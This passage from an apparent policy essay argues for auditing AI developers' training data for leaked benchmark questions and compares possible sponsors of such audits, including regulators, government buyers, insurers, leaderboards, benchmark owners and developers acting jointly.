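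A new test can't verify old scores. Arbor has already told its customers that Arbor 2.0 scored 82% on FieldTest 1.1, and some of them have signed contracts on that basis. A low score on new questions would make customers suspicious, but Arbor could reply that the new questions were harder. Only a search of the training corpus can show whether Arbor's statement about decontamination was true.

A test's privacy can also fail unnoticed. Some of FrontierMath's contributors did not know that OpenAI had access to the problems. A private test is valuable only while it stays private, so its owner has a particularly good reason to want developers' training data searched for it. The audit would support the private test rather than compete with it.

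A private test also does not prevent derivative contamination, where a model learns the answers from the sources used to write the questions. A search of the training corpus can often detect this.

Outsiders also can't check hidden tests for wrong answers, ambiguous wording or questions that favour one developer's model. An audit lets a benchmark stay public, so that anyone can find these flaws, while a few people examine the private training data.

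Testing models on new questions also has statistical limits. A competition such as AIME supplies only 30 problems at a time. If a model gets 24 of them right, its score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to distinguish models with similar scores. Designers can write a longer test, but in some fields that takes years. For example, a benchmark that follows patients for five years after treatment can't be renewed every year.

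The two methods would probably work best together, with new questions showing where an audit is worth the money. Suppose that Arbor 2.0 gets 82% on FieldTest and 74% on 1,000 new questions written to the same specification. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so a gap of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance. If other models show no such gap, the new questions are probably not much harder, and it makes sense to search Arbor's corpus. If Arbor 2.0 also scored 82% on the new questions, most buyers would not need the audit. Screening models this way would limit audits to a few suspicious cases, although it would miss a leak that had barely changed the score.

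### Who could sponsor the first audits

The accord's signatories will soon have auditors, but a contamination audit needs somebody who wants this particular question answered. Six kinds of sponsor are plausible:

| Sponsor | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand information and fine developers for false answers | May lack a legal purpose that covers benchmark scores |
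| Government buyer | Make an audit a condition of a contract | May care more about price and speed |
| Insurer | Ask for an audit before offering cover | Seldom loses money on an inflated score |
| Leaderboard | Label scores as audited or unaudited | Needs developers to keep submitting models |
| Benchmark owner | Set conditions for using the benchmark's name | Can't take back questions it has published |
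| Developers together | Adopt one rule for all of them | Could choose a rule that everyone passes |

Regulators have the strongest powers, and in the United States they may not need a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a false claim about decontamination could qualify. In privacy cases, the FTC has often made companies accept regular outside assessments for as long as 20 years, so it could order similar assessments of training data. But the FTC would first need evidence of deception, which is hard to get without seeing the training data. Political support is also doubtful. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI.

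The PCAOB-style body that Brundage and colleagues recommend could write the match rules and independence requirements that the accord lacks, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who ignored them. But it would take time to set up and would have little to oversee until someone began commissioning audits.

A government buyer could move faster because it can put its conditions in a contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. A health ministry that chose between models partly on a medical benchmark could require each bidder to let a named auditor search its training data for the benchmark's questions. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly lies to the federal government to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, so a claim in a bid would be much more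 credible than one in a system card. If the ministry also required a public report, hospitals could use it too.

Such a buyer must offer a contract large enough that the developer would accept an audit to win it. A town council that wants 200 chatbot accounts could not get any developer to open its training data. Even a large agency might drop the demand if the developer of the best model refused, since going without that model could harm the agency more than a slightly misleading score would.

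Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. They suggest that governments rule quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions and require AI companies that want public contracts to have insurance that explicitly covers AI. These measures could create demand for safety audits, but probably not for audits of general benchmarks. Medical benchmarks may be an exception, because a hospital's insurer could end up paying if the hospital relied on a score inflated by leaked questions and patients came to harm.

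Leaderboards can change their rules in days. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on the popular leaderboard LMArena with a version of Llama 4 that it had not released to the public. LMArena tightened its policies in response. A leaderboard could just as quickly add a column showing which scores an auditor had checked. Labeling scores this way would be wiser than banning unaudited models, because a leaderboard without the best-known models would lose its readers. But the label would put pressure on developers only if at least one of them had an audited score.

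Benchmark owners have less money but a more direct interest, because contamination makes their benchmarks less useful. They can copy the database industry, where the TPC requires an audit before a vendor publishes an official result. FieldTest's designers could register its name as a trademark and release version 1.2 on the condition that developers who advertise a score either publish an audit report or add the words "not audited". The condition could not cover version 1.1 or benchmarks such as MMLU, whose designers let anyone use them freely. A developer that disliked the condition could also advertise its score on a different benchmark, so only the owner of a very popular benchmark could insist on it.

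If all the leading developers agreed to audits at once, none of them would be at a disadvantage. They already have a suitable forum, since the companies that signed the White House accord agreed, according to Mascellino, to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They could add to those standards a common match rule and a yearly draw of benchmarks to audit. But they might settle on something like Arbor's 20-gram rule, which can be defeated by changing a few words, so somebody outside the industry should write the rule and run the draw.

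A large government buyer is probably the best first sponsor. It can pay for the audit, choose the auditor and insist on publication without waiting for new legislation. It could let the benchmark's owner set the match rule and begin with agreed-upon procedures on the fine-tuning corpus, which is small enough to count exactly. Once one such report was published, leaderboards could label the audited model, and other buyers would have a reason to ask why the remaining developers had no report.
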